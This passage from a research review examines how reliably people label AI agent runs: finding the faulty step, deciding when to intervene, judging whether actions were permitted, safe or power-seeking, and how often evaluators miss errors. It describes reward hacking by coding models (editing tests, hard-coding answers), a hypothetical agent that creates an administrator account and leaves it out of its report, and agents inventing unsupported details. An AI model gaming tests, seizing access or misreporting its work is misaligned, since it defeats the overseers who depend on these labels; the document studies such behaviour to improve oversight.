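The 56.1% from In and colleagues is a share of marked steps, not of runs, so it can be high even when experts agree on the main cause of a failure. Suppose three experts all mark the same serious error, and each adds one minor error that the others ignore. Three of the four marked steps then have only one expert's mark each, a share of 75%. The published shares imply that when one expert marked a step, any given colleague also marked it about 48% of the time. That is still low for people with five to ten years of experience in AI who had passed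 an interview and a trial annotation.

Length probably explains some of the difference between the datasets. Runs in Who&When average 22 steps, about a seventh of the average in *LongRCA Bench*, so evaluators have fewer steps to search. The content of the logs also matters. Who&When shows only what the agents produced, whereas Chen and colleagues recorded everything each agent received as input. They estimate that for at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone. Evaluators of those runs may disagree because they have to guess what the agents had been told.

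### One cause or several?

Evaluators may disagree about which step caused a failure because they often miss the one true cause, or because several steps are defensible answers. More careful checking would help only in the first case. The second calls for a stricter definition of the faulty step or for labels that allow more than one step.

Evaluators have many chances to miss the cause of a failure in a long run. In *LongRCA Bench*, the agreed faulty step comes a median of 48 steps before the end, and more than 100 steps follow it in 28.4% of runs. An evaluator who works backwards from the failure can easily stop at a later step that only carried the error forward.

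The final review in *LongRCA Bench* also gives some support to the idea of a single cause. Two experts settled the students' disputes, and a last check removed only 60 of 1,200 runs for ambiguous causes, invalid labels or weak evidence, so at least 95% of the runs ended with one accepted answer. But the definition requires the earliest qualifying step, so the experts could choose between two good candidates by their position in the log. This shows that the rule can be applied, but the rejected steps may also have been reasonable choices.

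In and colleagues argue that many failures have several valid causes, because evaluators differ on what the agent should have done. In their example, one analyst expects an agent to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The first analyst considers the decision to write code a mistake, but the second sees no mistake until later. In and colleagues gave their experts no guidance on which strategy to prefer, so that such differences could appear.

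Their disagreement figures cannot prove the point, because careless experts would also mark different steps. The experts' written reasons could provide better evidence if a researcher showed each expert's explanations to the other two. If experts then withdrew their own answers, the disagreement was probably a mistake, but if they accepted each other's answers as well as their own, the run has more than one defensible cause. In and colleagues used a language model to combine the explanations but did not send them back to the experts.

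The definitions of a faulty step are stronger evidence that disagreement has several causes. Suppose an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier fails to catch it. Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, because until then the team could still have recovered. Zhang, Feng and colleagues blame the agent that invented the fact, and state that a missed check never replaces the original error as the faulty step. Two evaluators who both read this run perfectly could still give different answers if they followed different guidelines.

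Evaluators can disagree even when they use the same definition. Suppose a run contains two unrelated mistakes, either of which would have made it fail. If an evaluator using the Who&When test corrects one and leaves the other in place, the run still fails, so neither mistake is decisive. If the evaluator instead assumes that the agent acts correctly from the first correction onwards, the earlier mistake is decisive. The definition includes adjusting later actions "to ensure correctness", which favours the second reading, but evaluators still have to imagine how the corrected run would have gone.

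One run in *LongRCA Bench* shows how mistaken and defensible answers can occur together. A user asked for a three-day trip for one person from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale, for at most $1,200. The accommodation agent mistook nightly prices for the price of the whole two-night stay. The team's final plan had flights for $596 and a room that actually cost $634, so it came to $1,230 before food and was over budget.

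| Step | Event | Is it a defensible answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | The hotel search returns prices without stating that they are per night | Possibly, if the evaluator blames unclear data |
| 73 | The accommodation agent records one property at "$483 for 2 nights" | Yes, as the earliest misreading |
| 74 | It makes the same mistake with the $317 property that the team later chooses | Yes, as the misreading that reached the final plan |
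| 86 | The planner spends the money that seems to be left on food and activities | Hardly, because it only acts on the earlier error |
| Later | The verifier approves the budget | Yes, under the definition of Chen and colleagues |
| Near the end | The manager corrects an unrelated sum from $357 to $257 | No, because this error was repaired |

The reference label is step 73, but the team never chose the property in that step, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues note that the log does not show that step 74 depended on it. Correcting only step 73 might still have left the plan over budget. The Who&When test could therefore select step 74, while the definition of Chen and colleagues points to the verifier.

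An evaluator who chose the manager's faulty sum would be wrong under all three definitions. So would one who chose step 220, where the final plan appears, because the plan had gone wrong long before. The benchmark's checker could have added to the confusion, since it failed the plan for breaches of common sense and never ran the budget test. If one student chose step 73, another step 74 and a third step 220, the first two could reasonably disagree and the third would be wrong, but percent agreement would count all three pairs as disagreements.

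Re-running the agent could settle some disputes over which step was faulty. Chen and colleagues supply each run with a working copy of its environment, so a researcher can correct a suspected step and watch what follows. In their tests of an automatic method, they watched only the next three steps. They had found that many failures come from the design of the whole system, and that correcting a step often does not make the run succeed. When the design is at fault, looking for one faulty step may be the wrong approach, because the system is likely to fail again elsewhere.

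The labels are still useful for comparing automatic methods, despite the disputes. Zhang, Feng and colleagues scored six methods 10,000 times on the 294 runs with several labels, each time picking one student's label at random for every run. The method that was best at finding the exact step came first every time. The rest of the ranking was less stable when they accepted any answer within five steps, and the full order of the six methods stayed the same in only 72% of the draws. A developer can probably trust a clear winner in such a test, but not a small difference between two methods lower in the ranking.

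### When to intervene

An evaluator looking for the faulty step in a finished run knows how the run ended. Someone watching an agent at work has to decide, without knowing the outcome, whether a mistake could do enough harm to justify interrupting an agent that might still correct it.

In one small study, three annotators labelled 56 actions for intervention. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.047, which means they disagreed about 95% as much as they would have if the labels had been shuffled at random.

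All 56 actions came from a single trajectory, however, so the result depends heavily on that run. The labels within it are not independent, since one disagreement about a plan can affect the labels of every action that follows from it. Agreement might be near-perfect in a run where an agent is about to delete a user's files. The study shows that there can be almost no agreement on when to intervene, but not how often this happens.

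Alpha can also be low when annotators choose nearly the same moment. Suppose three annotators each mark one of 56 actions as the moment to intervene, and they choose three consecutive actions. With yes-or-no labels, alpha is about −0.01, the same as if they had chosen actions at the beginning, middle and end of the run. For a person supervising the agent, only the first case is close to agreement.

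Evaluators are still likely to disagree widely about when to intervene, because many mistakes aren't apparent when they happen. In the desktop runs that Hu and colleagues studied, errors went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% came to light only at the final step. An evaluator who wants clear evidence before interrupting will often act much later than one who acts on suspicion.

A mistake can become harder to repair the longer it goes uncorrected. Hu and colleagues restarted failed runs at different points after the original mistake and let the agent continue without a hint. Agents recovered in 48 of 619 cases when restarted immediately after the mistake, but in none of 180 when restarted 25 steps later. The later group contains only failures that stayed hidden for a long time, so delay may not be the only reason for the difference.

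Evaluators can agree on the cause of a failure and still disagree on when to intervene. In the travel example, one could stop the accommodation agent as soon as it misreads a price. Another could wait until the planner commits the money, and a third could leave the problem to the verifier, which is supposed to check the budget. Their choices depend on how much they trust the verifier and how disruptive an interruption would be, neither of which is in a log. Guidelines could ask evaluators to mark separately the earliest action at which an interruption would have been justified and the latest at which it would still have prevented the harm.

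## Agreement on whether an action was intended, safe or power-seeking

Before anyone interrupts an agent or penalises it in training, they have to decide whether its action was acceptable. The end state of a run is often not enough to judge this, because an agent can reach the right result by forbidden means or try something forbidden and fail.

Reward hacking means raising the score by defeating the task's purpose. For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 runs in which a small coding model tried to pass tests. Their label covers any attempted shortcut, such as deleting a failing test or printing the expected answers, whether or not it worked. In 150 runs, the code contained a shortcut but still passed a hidden set of tests, so the end state looked like an honest success. In another 4,218 runs, the model wrote answers to particular test cases into its code and still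 failed.

To label an action, an evaluator must infer what the agent had permission to do, what it could have known and whether it needed to act.

Whether an action was permitted depends on whose wishes count. One of Jiang and colleagues' prompts told the model to make the tests report success "by any means necessary". They still labelled edited tests as shortcuts, because they compared the code with the general solution the designer wanted. An evaluator who went by the prompt could call the same edit intended. Permission also does not make an action safe. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which a user approves in advance the sharing of customers' personal data with outsiders and then becomes unavailable, and it still classifies sharing the data as unsafe.

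In one *ATBench* example, a user asks an agent to record a positive COVID-19 test, citing confirmed laboratory results. The system reports that the result is unverified and conflicts with a negative one only after the agent has recorded it. The reference label is "unsafe" because the agent skipped a required check. An evaluator who thinks an agent may rely on the user's word could reasonably disagree.

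*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 pairs of coding tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one fact that determines whether a precaution is warranted, such as whether lost data can be regenerated. In 89 pairs, the instructions are identical and the fact appears only in the code repository, so an evaluator who read only the instructions and the agent's actions could not tell a sensible precaution from a needless one.

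### An administrator account

Suppose a user asks an agent to deploy a new version of a website. The agent's account cannot restart the web server, but it can add users. The agent creates an administrator account and uses it to restart the server, and the new site works. The table shows how the label changes depending on what the agent was permitted to do and what it does next. Power-seeking here means gaining or keeping access, resources or influence beyond what the task needs.

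| What the agent was told | What it does afterwards | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| It may create a temporary administrator account but must delete it | Deletes the account and reports it | Intended and safe |
| Same | Leaves the account active | Creating it was permitted, leaving it was not |
| Nothing in the instruction, but the deployment manual prescribes a temporary account | Deletes the account and reports it | Permitted, if the agent had the manual |
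| Nothing about accounts anywhere | Deletes the account and reports it | Disputed |
| Same | Keeps the account and omits it from its report | Unauthorised, and possible evidence of power-seeking |
| It must use its own account and ask the operations team for more access | Deletes the account and reports it | Unauthorised, though with less lasting harm |

The disputed row is hard to label even with written guidelines. Ning and colleagues told their annotators to prefer "aligned" whenever an action could plausibly support the user's goal, and creating the account plainly did. Under the same guidelines, an action is misaligned if it reasonably risks a security breach the user did not want. One evaluator may see a new administrator password as a serious risk, while another may dismiss it because the account existed for only a minute. Ning and colleagues report that most disagreements between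 their annotators were about how severe a harm was.

What the agent does later matters more for some labels than for others. Ning and colleagues asked for a verdict on the current action alone, so deleting the account ten steps later could not excuse creating it. *ATBench* asks for a verdict on the whole run, which can take the deletion into account. Deletion is good evidence that the agent wanted the account only for the deployment, but it does not show that the agent had permission to create it. An evaluator who reads to the end before judging the creation may confuse the agent's purpose with its permission.

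Necessity is harder to check. An existing deployment role might have been enough, but if the agent never looked for one, the evaluator cannot tell from the log. The evaluator would need access to the server's settings or to someone who knows them.

### Published agreement

Ning and colleagues' dataset, MisActBench, has the largest set of human labels on single actions. One experienced annotator removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty area. Three annotators then independently labelled the remaining 2,264 actions as aligned or as one of three kinds of misalignment: following a malicious instruction, causing unintended harm, or doing something irrelevant to the task. Fleiss' kappa was 0.84, which, given the final mix of labels, means that two annotators agreed on about 90% of actions. The labels apply to actions before they run, but the annotators also saw the screen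 immediately afterwards, which may have helped them agree.

Shang and colleagues cut off existing agent runs at a risky moment and had AI models write the next thought and action. Three people labelled each of 243 samples on one of three questions: whether the action was safe, what type of response it was (for example, carrying out the request, asking for confirmation or refusing), or how far the agent's written reasoning recognised the risk.

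Two datasets cover reward hacking in code. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) describes TRACE, a set of coding sessions that an AI agent wrote with and without reward hacks. Three software engineers judged whether each session contained a hack and, if so, which of 54 types. Jiang and colleagues had one annotator label 305 of their runs without seeing the existing labels, most of which came from an AI judge. The annotator used a language model to help read the code but made every decision. This comparison measures how well one person matched the dataset's labels, not how often two people would agree.

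*ATBench* also compares people's labels with the final labels. Three graduate students who had worked on agent safety each labelled 50 unsafe runs for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm.

| Source | Judgement | Items | Percent agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Aligned, or which kind of misalignment | 2,264 | About 90 (estimated) | 0.84 |
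| Shang and colleagues | Was the action safe? | 84 | 88.9 | 0.76 |
| Shang and colleagues | What type of response was it? | 77 | 78.4 | 0.73 |
| Shang and colleagues | How far did the reasoning recognise the risk? | 82 | 63.8 | 0.51 |
| Deshpande and colleagues (TRACE) | Is there a reward hack? | Not given | Not given | 0.78 |
| Deshpande and colleagues (TRACE) | Which type? | Not given | Not given | 0.82 |
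| Jiang and colleagues | Is there a shortcut? (one person against the labels) | 305 | 97.0 | 0.94 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Which exact category? (same) | 305 | 78.5 | About 0.7 (estimated) |
| *ATBench* | Source of the risk (three people against the labels) | 50 | 84.7 | Not given |
| *ATBench* | Way the agent failed (same) | 50 | 67.3 | Not given |
| *ATBench* | Resulting harm (same) | 50 | 84.7 | Not given |

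The last column gives Fleiss' kappa for Ning and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha for Shang and colleagues, and Cohen's kappa for the two reward-hacking datasets.

Two people may agree with each other less often than each agrees with the final labels. If two students each matched the failure-type label on 67% of runs, and their errors were independent, both would match it on only 45% of runs. Their agreement with each other would be somewhat higher, because they could also choose the same wrong answer.

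### Whether an action was wrong, and in what way

People tend to agree more on whether something was wrong than on what kind of problem it was. This is partly arithmetic, because when "nothing wrong" is one of the categories, two evaluators who choose the same category also agree on whether anything was wrong. Percent agreement on the category therefore can't exceed percent agreement on whether anything was wrong, and only the size of the gap is informative.

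In the sample from Jiang and colleagues, the annotator disagreed with the dataset on the exact category in about 66 runs, but disagreed on whether there was a shortcut in only nine. Most of the category disagreements were between similar labels, such as hard-coding the outputs and adding a special case for a known input. After correcting for chance, agreement was still lower on the category (kappa of roughly 0.7) than on whether there was a shortcut (0.94).

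Most of the nine disputes were about definitions. In five, the model had made the test file invalid or changed its expected outputs, and the annotator did not count this as a shortcut. Two were borderline special cases. In the last two, the dataset's label was wrong, because the model had printed a constant that was the correct answer for every input.

The *ATBench* labels show a similar contrast. Five reviewers checked all 1,000 runs and changed 5 of the verdicts of safe or unsafe (0.5%) and 165 of the roughly 1,500 category labels (11%). But the reviewers were correcting existing labels, and the software that wrote the runs had planned each one as safe or unsafe. The three students labelled only runs already known to be unsafe, so their results don't measure how often people agree on whether a run is safe.

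Their results do show that some questions about type are much harder than others. The students matched the final label on 84.7% of runs when choosing among ten categories of resulting harm, but on only 67.3% when choosing among fourteen ways the agent could fail. Four extra categories are unlikely to explain such a difference, and overlapping definitions probably matter more. In one *ATBench* example, a user tells an agent to remove someone from a support group and unassign all of that person's tickets. The agent does so without asking for confirmation, affecting 14 tickets, and the failure is labelled "unconfirmed or over-privileged action". But the agent also passes the group's identifier to a tool that expects a membership identifier, which fits "improper tool use". The administrator account raises the same problem, since an evaluator could call it over-privileged, a departure from procedure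 or bad planning.

The other two datasets support the pattern less. Shang and colleagues found 88.9% agreement on safety and 78.4% on the type of response, but two people would agree by chance on about 54% of the safety labels and only 20% of the types. After correcting for chance, the alpha values are almost equal. The types also describe ways of responding to a request, most of which can be safe or unsafe, so this comparison doesn't really test whether people agree on how a response is wrong.

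TRACE found the reverse, with higher agreement on a hack's type (a kappa of 0.82) than on whether a hack exists (0.78). If the figures cover all 517 sessions in the final dataset, this difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. It may also reflect how the sessions were written. The AI agent received the name and description of one type of hack and wrote a session to illustrate it, so an engineer who noticed the hack had a good chance of recognising its type.

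A developer who wants to discourage every shortcut can therefore merge the categories and lose little. The disagreement matters more to someone who wants to fix the cause, because a missing confirmation and a wrong identifier need different fixes.

### Staged and filtered examples

All of these datasets contain staged runs, which probably makes agreement look better than it would on ordinary runs. The clearest effect comes from the proportion of violations. In the sample from Jiang and colleagues, the annotator agreed with 158 of 165 shortcut labels and 138 of 140 honest ones. Shortcuts made up more than half of that sample, but they appeared in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs without prompts that encouraged cheating. If the annotator were equally consistent on those 4,000 runs, percent agreement would rise to about 98.5% while kappa would fall from 0.94 to about 0.54. The annotator would label about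 57 honest runs as shortcuts and agree with the dataset's shortcut label on about 34 others. This estimate is rough because it depends on two disputed honest runs and does not allow for evaluators missing more violations when violations are rare.

Staged violations may also be easier to see. In one deviation that Ning and colleagues planted in harmless runs, the agent deletes a user's video after extracting its subtitles. Their figures imply that about 184 of the 210 harmful unintended actions were planted. Among misaligned actions that involved no attacker, an AI detector caught 72.5% in the runs with planted deviations and 66.5% in the other runs. This suggests a modest difference in difficulty for the detector, but Ning and colleagues do not report human agreement separately for the two groups.

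*ATBench* may make it clearer than usual what the user has permitted. Its simulated users tend to put all the background and constraints into one request, whereas real users often write short requests and add details later. In the administrator account example, a real user might never mention accounts, and evaluators would then be likely to disagree about whether the action was permitted.

Filtering out disputed items can raise agreement. In TRACE, reviewers accepted about 81% of the sessions, so they rejected roughly 120, and rejections were more common for subjective types of hack. If the kappa of 0.78 describes only the accepted sessions, and the engineers would have agreed on half of the rejected ones, including the rejected sessions would have lowered kappa to about 0.63.

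The filter in MisActBench probably affected kappa less. Suppose it removed 500 steps. If all three annotators would have called those steps aligned, keeping them would have raised kappa slightly, to 0.85. If the annotators would have split two to one between "aligned" and "irrelevant" on every step, keeping them would have lowered kappa to about 0.67. The higher figure is more plausible because the guidelines classify waiting and clicking on blank areas as aligned.

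Shang and colleagues deliberately included samples on which AI judges had disagreed. The most common verdict of five AI judges on safety matched the human label for 78.6% of all samples and 97.4% of those on which the five judges agreed. A dataset containing only the unanimous samples would have made the judges look almost perfect. These figures compare AI judges with people, but people may well also disagree with each other about the samples on which AI judges disagree.

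To measure the effect on people, a study would need to give the same evaluators both staged runs and unfiltered ordinary runs, with the same guidelines and without telling them which were which. None of these projects did this, so the size of the effect is unknown. MisActBench's kappa of 0.84 is a poor predictor of agreement on a company's everyday agent logs.

### Power-seeking

None of these datasets has a label for power-seeking, so none shows whether people agree on it. Labels for general safety cannot substitute for one. The nearest category in *ATBench*, "unconfirmed or over-privileged action", includes spending money or changing files without the user's consent, which an agent can do without gaining power, for example by buying the wrong laptop.

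MisActBench comes closer in its content, because its templates for planted deviations include changing file permissions, installing software and setting up programs that run automatically without authorisation. All of these could extend an agent's control over a computer. But the annotators had to put such actions in the same category as deleting a file by mistake, and the kappa covers all categories together.

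Evaluators may disagree about whether an action is power-seeking if that depends on the agent's purpose, because they must infer the purpose from the agent's actions and written reasoning. In the study by Shang and colleagues, evaluators agreed least when judging how far an agent recognised a risk in its reasoning (alpha 0.51), and inferring a purpose seems harder. A definition based on effects would avoid part of the problem, because evaluators can check whether an agent gained access and kept it, but they would still have to agree on how much access the task needed.

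Researchers could measure agreement directly with a design like the paired tasks of Luo and colleagues. They could show evaluators several versions of the administrator-account run that differ in one fact, such as whether the user allowed the account or whether the agent deleted it. For each version, evaluators would say separately whether the agent gained access, whether the task required it, whether the agent had permission and whether it kept the access afterwards. If evaluators agreed on all four but still disagreed on "power-seeking", the problem would be the definition. If they disagreed on whether the task required the access, they would need more information about the server.

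## How often evaluators are wrong, and in which direction

To measure how often evaluators are wrong, researchers need labels they can treat as correct, and every source of such labels has a weakness. Measured error rates run from about 5% to 60%, largely because some failures are much harder to see than others. People tested on both right and wrong results accepted wrong ones far more often than they rejected right ones.

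### Where the correct answer comes from

A script that checks the end state applies the same test to every run, but it tests only what its author thought of. Lù and colleagues compared benchmark scripts with their experts' judgments. The scripts rejected many successful runs, and about 16% of the runs they accepted were failures.

Researchers can instead plant an error in a successful run, so they know where it is. Who&When Pro, a dataset that *ReCast* (2026) uses to train and test a method for finding faulty steps, contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. It includes a run only if the planted error turned a success into a failure, which is good evidence that the error was the cause. But this rule leaves out errors that the agent noticed and repaired.

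Tests with planted faults can also make evaluators look better than they are. In a test described in *trajectory-judge* (2026), an AI judge saw only the agent's final reply, which most types of planted fault left unchanged. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the original, fault-free runs just as often, so it had detected nothing. A person who rejects half of all runs would likewise "catch" half of the planted faults. A fair test therefore includes fault-free runs and subtracts the rate at which evaluators flag them from the rate at which they flag faulty ones.

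An expert who re-reads a run can judge things that no script can test, but experts apply their own guidelines and might disagree with each other. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two annotators who had seen no other labels judged whether agents had genuinely verified their work in 40 runs. Their kappa on that question was only 0.29, so an evaluator's error rate would depend heavily on which annotator supplied the reference labels.

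Annotators can reach consensus on a wrong label. The three annotators working for Chen and colleagues often gave different first labels for the faulty step, then discussed their labels until they were unanimous. One confident annotator could have talked the others out of a correct label.

A voting rule can cause the reference to miss real errors. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three annotators look for errors in 1,373 steps and, to keep out subjective calls, counted a step as an error only if all three had marked it independently. If each annotator spots 80% of real errors, and their misses are independent, all three spot only 51% of them (0.8³). The reference then treats the other 49% as sound steps, and an evaluator who correctly marks one of these is counted as making a false rejection. A majority vote would keep about 90% of the errors under the same assumptions.

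### What agreement implies about error

Agreement between two evaluators puts a lower limit on their error rate even when there is no reference label, because one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree about success. Suppose each is wrong on a share e of runs, independently of the other. The first is wrong and the second right with probability e(1 − e), and the reverse is equally likely, so they disagree at the rate

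2e(1 − e)

In the study by Lù and colleagues, two experts labelling the same run agreed on success 89.3% of the time. If each expert errs independently at the same rate e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this equal to the observed 10.7% disagreement gives an error rate of about 5.7% per expert. The same calculation gives about 11.5% for the contractors in CUAVerifierBench, who agreed on 79.6% of outcomes.

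Independence is a doubtful assumption, because both evaluators read the same log. A misleading summary or a detail buried in one screenshot can fool them both. A more general formula allows for this. If d is the share of runs on which they disagree and b is the share that both get wrong, then

average error rate = d/2 + b

Each disagreement adds one error to the pair's total, and each shared mistake adds two. Agreement figures give the rate of disagreement (d) but not the rate of shared mistakes (b). The table shows how much this matters when agreement is 89.3%.

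| Runs that both evaluators get wrong | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.3% (independent errors) | 5.7% |
| 5% | About 10% |
| 10% | About 15% |
| 20% | About 25% |

With this level of agreement, the average error rate cannot be below 5.35%, but it could be several times higher.

The average also mixes easy runs with hard ones. Suppose the runs with two labels had the same mix as the full dataset, and the experts made no mistakes on runs that stopped at the step limit. All the disagreement would then fall on the 46% of runs that the agent ended itself. The experts would disagree on about 23% of these, which implies that each expert had an error rate of about 14%, even if their errors were independent.

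### Re-checks of published labels

Several groups have rechecked labels that people had made or assumed. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-read some of the runs that Lù and colleagues' experts had accepted, and Deshpande and colleagues had reviewers check the annotations in *TRAIL*. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the errors in MALT, its 2025 dataset of agent runs labelled for behaviour such as reward hacking. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined part of Who&When.

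| Labels checked | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues: runs labelled successful | 30 runs | Expert judged 8 to be failures |
| *TRAIL*: errors in SWE-bench records | 444 spans | Reviewers revised 5.63% |
| *TRAIL*: errors in GAIA records | 697 spans | Reviewers revised 5.31% |
| MALT: runs presumed harmless | 8,229 runs | METR estimates that 6% of labels are wrong |
| Who&When: faulty step in GAIA runs | 29 runs | Ma and colleagues found 14 labels uncertain |

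Rosset and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.27 (8 of 30), but this figure is the share of accepted runs that an expert later judged wrong. A false positive rate would be the share of failed runs that the first evaluators accepted. The sample was also selective, because the expert reviewed only high-quality runs that the agent had ended itself.

In one of the eight, the task was to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a mobile screenshot. The original evaluator seems to have missed this. Some of the other seven may reflect a different standard, because the expert followed the guidelines of Rosset and colleagues.

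The result is still worse than expected from the agreement figure. If evaluators erred independently on 14% of the runs that agents had ended themselves, about 12% of their acceptances would be wrong, or three to four in 30. Shared mistakes or stricter guidelines could explain the difference. Chance could also explain much of it, since there were only 30 runs and the 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 44%.

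The revision rates in *TRAIL* probably understate how often annotators were wrong. Deshpande and colleagues read the low rates as high agreement between annotators, but the reviewers were correcting existing labels, and a reviewer who can see a label may keep it unless something looks wrong. Most spans also contain no error, so many needed no revision. Across the whole dataset, annotators marked errors in 19% of SWE-bench spans and 39% of GAIA spans. If the reviewed records were similar, and every revision concerned a span with an error, the reviewers revised about one in six of the spans with errors. They most often revised labels for hallucinations and for "resource abuse", which includes calling a tool too many times.

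METR's 6% is a different kind of error rate because it applies to runs that nobody had thoroughly checked. Contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 of the 10,919 runs in MALT, including every run labelled as showing a suspect behaviour. The other 8,229 count as harmless because keyword searches, checks for unusual scores and automated classification did not flag them. Based on the reviewed runs, METR estimates that 6% of these "harmless" labels are wrong, or about 490 runs. All of these errors would be missed violations, since the group has no other label.

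Ma and colleagues found larger problems with labels for the faulty step. In 7 of their 14 uncertain cases, they could see no clear error at the step the original experts had chosen. In 9, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In 5, blame was hard to divide between agents. In one case with both of these last two problems, a supervising agent told another to click a button that didn't exist, and the second agent clicked something unrelated without reporting the problem.

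AI models that tried to find the faulty step scored much lower when the label was uncertain. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. However, Ma and colleagues found the uncertain labels by comparing the labels with the models' answers. Labels that the models contradicted may have received closer scrutiny, which would exaggerate the gap.

Ma and colleagues also tested an AI model's diagnoses by correcting the suspected step and running the agent again from there. They could confirm or refute only 30% to 60% of the diagnoses. Sometimes any of several corrections could make the same run succeed, so a successful rerun does not prove that the other candidates were wrong.

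Evaluators may also tend to place the faulty step too late in a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the step people chose in Who&When often comes after the point where the wrong belief first entered a plan or a list of facts. Not all of these labels are mistakes, because a false belief may do no harm until an agent acts on it. But some may come from evaluators who traced the failure backwards and stopped too soon.

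### Planted defects

Planting a defect lets researchers count misses directly, without relying on a second person's judgement as re-checks do. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent.

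Participants found and repaired the defect in 28 of 71 cases and missed it in 43, or 61%. Success varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed.

Participants rarely knew when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for repaired ones, so a project that sends only low-confidence labels for a second review would miss most of these errors.

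This study measured whether participants repaired a defect, which is slightly different from asking them for a verdict on a finished run. A participant who noticed a defect but failed to repair it counted as having missed it, which raises the miss rate. The repair requirement also meant that nobody could score well by rejecting everything. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time went into the repair.

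A 61% miss rate is compatible with the much lower error rates implied by agreement between evaluators, because Dissanayake and colleagues chose defects that gave no outward sign. Ordinary collections of runs also include many successes and obvious failures, so an evaluator could be right about 94% of all runs and still miss most of the hidden defects.

### False acceptance and false rejection

Most of the re-checks cannot show whether false acceptances or false rejections are more common. Rosset and colleagues' expert re-read only accepted runs, so they could find only false acceptances. METR's estimate likewise covers only runs presumed harmless. Comparing the two kinds of error requires both right and wrong results, as in the user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

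In their last study, 12 people each judged eight answers from a web agent, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary display for four answers and the new checklist display for the other four. The published averages imply the following counts.

| Display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Checklist-based | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Overall, participants accepted 46% of the wrong answers and rejected 4% of the right ones. The 46% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary failures, because the researchers favoured tasks that nobody could verify from a single screenshot. But the earlier study with three kinds of summary showed the same imbalance, and when the contractors in CUAVerifierBench changed 34 outcome verdicts after seeing an AI judge's reasons, they changed 31 of them from success to failure.

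This imbalance is to be expected, because overlooking a fault always leads to acceptance, while a false rejection requires the evaluator to see a fault that isn't there. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable or that the agent had supplied evidence. They also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

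False rejections probably have other causes. Some participants became suspicious when an agent approached a task differently than they would have, which could lead them to reject a correct but unusual solution. A strict reading of the task could have the same effect. Projects with vague instructions or unfamiliar methods may therefore see more false rejections than these studies did.

At the rates above, whether false acceptances outnumber false rejections depends on how many runs fail. If 500 of 1,000 runs fail, evaluators would accept about 229 failures and reject about 21 successes. If only 50 fail, they would accept about 23 failures and reject about 40 successes. The two errors would be equally common when about 8% of runs fail. This threshold is very uncertain because it rests on only two false rejections, but false rejections can become the more common error as agents improve, even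 if evaluators' error rates stay the same.

### What evaluators miss

Many misses occur near the end of a run, after a search that looks sound. The first four examples in the table come from one contractor who worked for Rosset and colleagues. The fifth is an error that their AI judge caught and they think people would probably miss. The last two come from the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which participants worked with the agent and could change its plan.

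| Miss | Example | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't return the answer | It finds the names of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but leaves the list out of its reply | Compare the reply alone with the request |
| It makes the wrong final choice | It filters correctly for a used Porsche 911 but does not choose the cheapest | Look at the other results |
| It claims more than the evidence supports | It lists plausible services at UPS collection points that no screenshot shows | Find a source for each claim |
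| It treats a filter as confirmation | It selects weekly cleaning on one site, then recommends a cleaner found elsewhere | Check what that cleaner offers |
| It misreports a detail | It reports a 6.2% improvement in a model's captions, but the page it read gives 2.8% | Compare each figure with the page |
| It fills a gap with a guess | It estimates an aquarium's youth ticket price after failing to find it | Ask where the figure came from |
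| It stops searching too soon | It is asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site but doesn't scroll to the relevant section | Visit the site |

The contractor at first gave too much credit to runs that looked methodical, and sometimes filled gaps in the evidence with background knowledge. The services listed for the collection points sounded like normal UPS services, so it was easy to overlook that they didn't appear in the screenshots. An agent trained on such verdicts could learn to make plausible claims without checking them.

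Evaluators who know the subject may still miss errors this way, and their knowledge could even make a miss more likely if they fill in facts that the agent never found. Evaluators also sometimes notice an error and accept the result anyway. One participant saw that the agent had returned only five of six relevant recipes but considered that good enough. The request was for all of them, so this would be a false acceptance under a strict reference label, even though the person who wanted the recipes was satisfied.

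An AI judge had pointed out the problem in all of the contractor's examples, so they are weak evidence about faults that people and AI judges both overlook. An incomplete search is probably one such fault, because everything in the log can be true. In the aquarium task, the agent estimated the youth price in six runs, and three participants noticed. They could see a figure and ask about its source. But an evaluator who reads only the log cannot know about a recipe that the agent never found.

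## Vague guidelines

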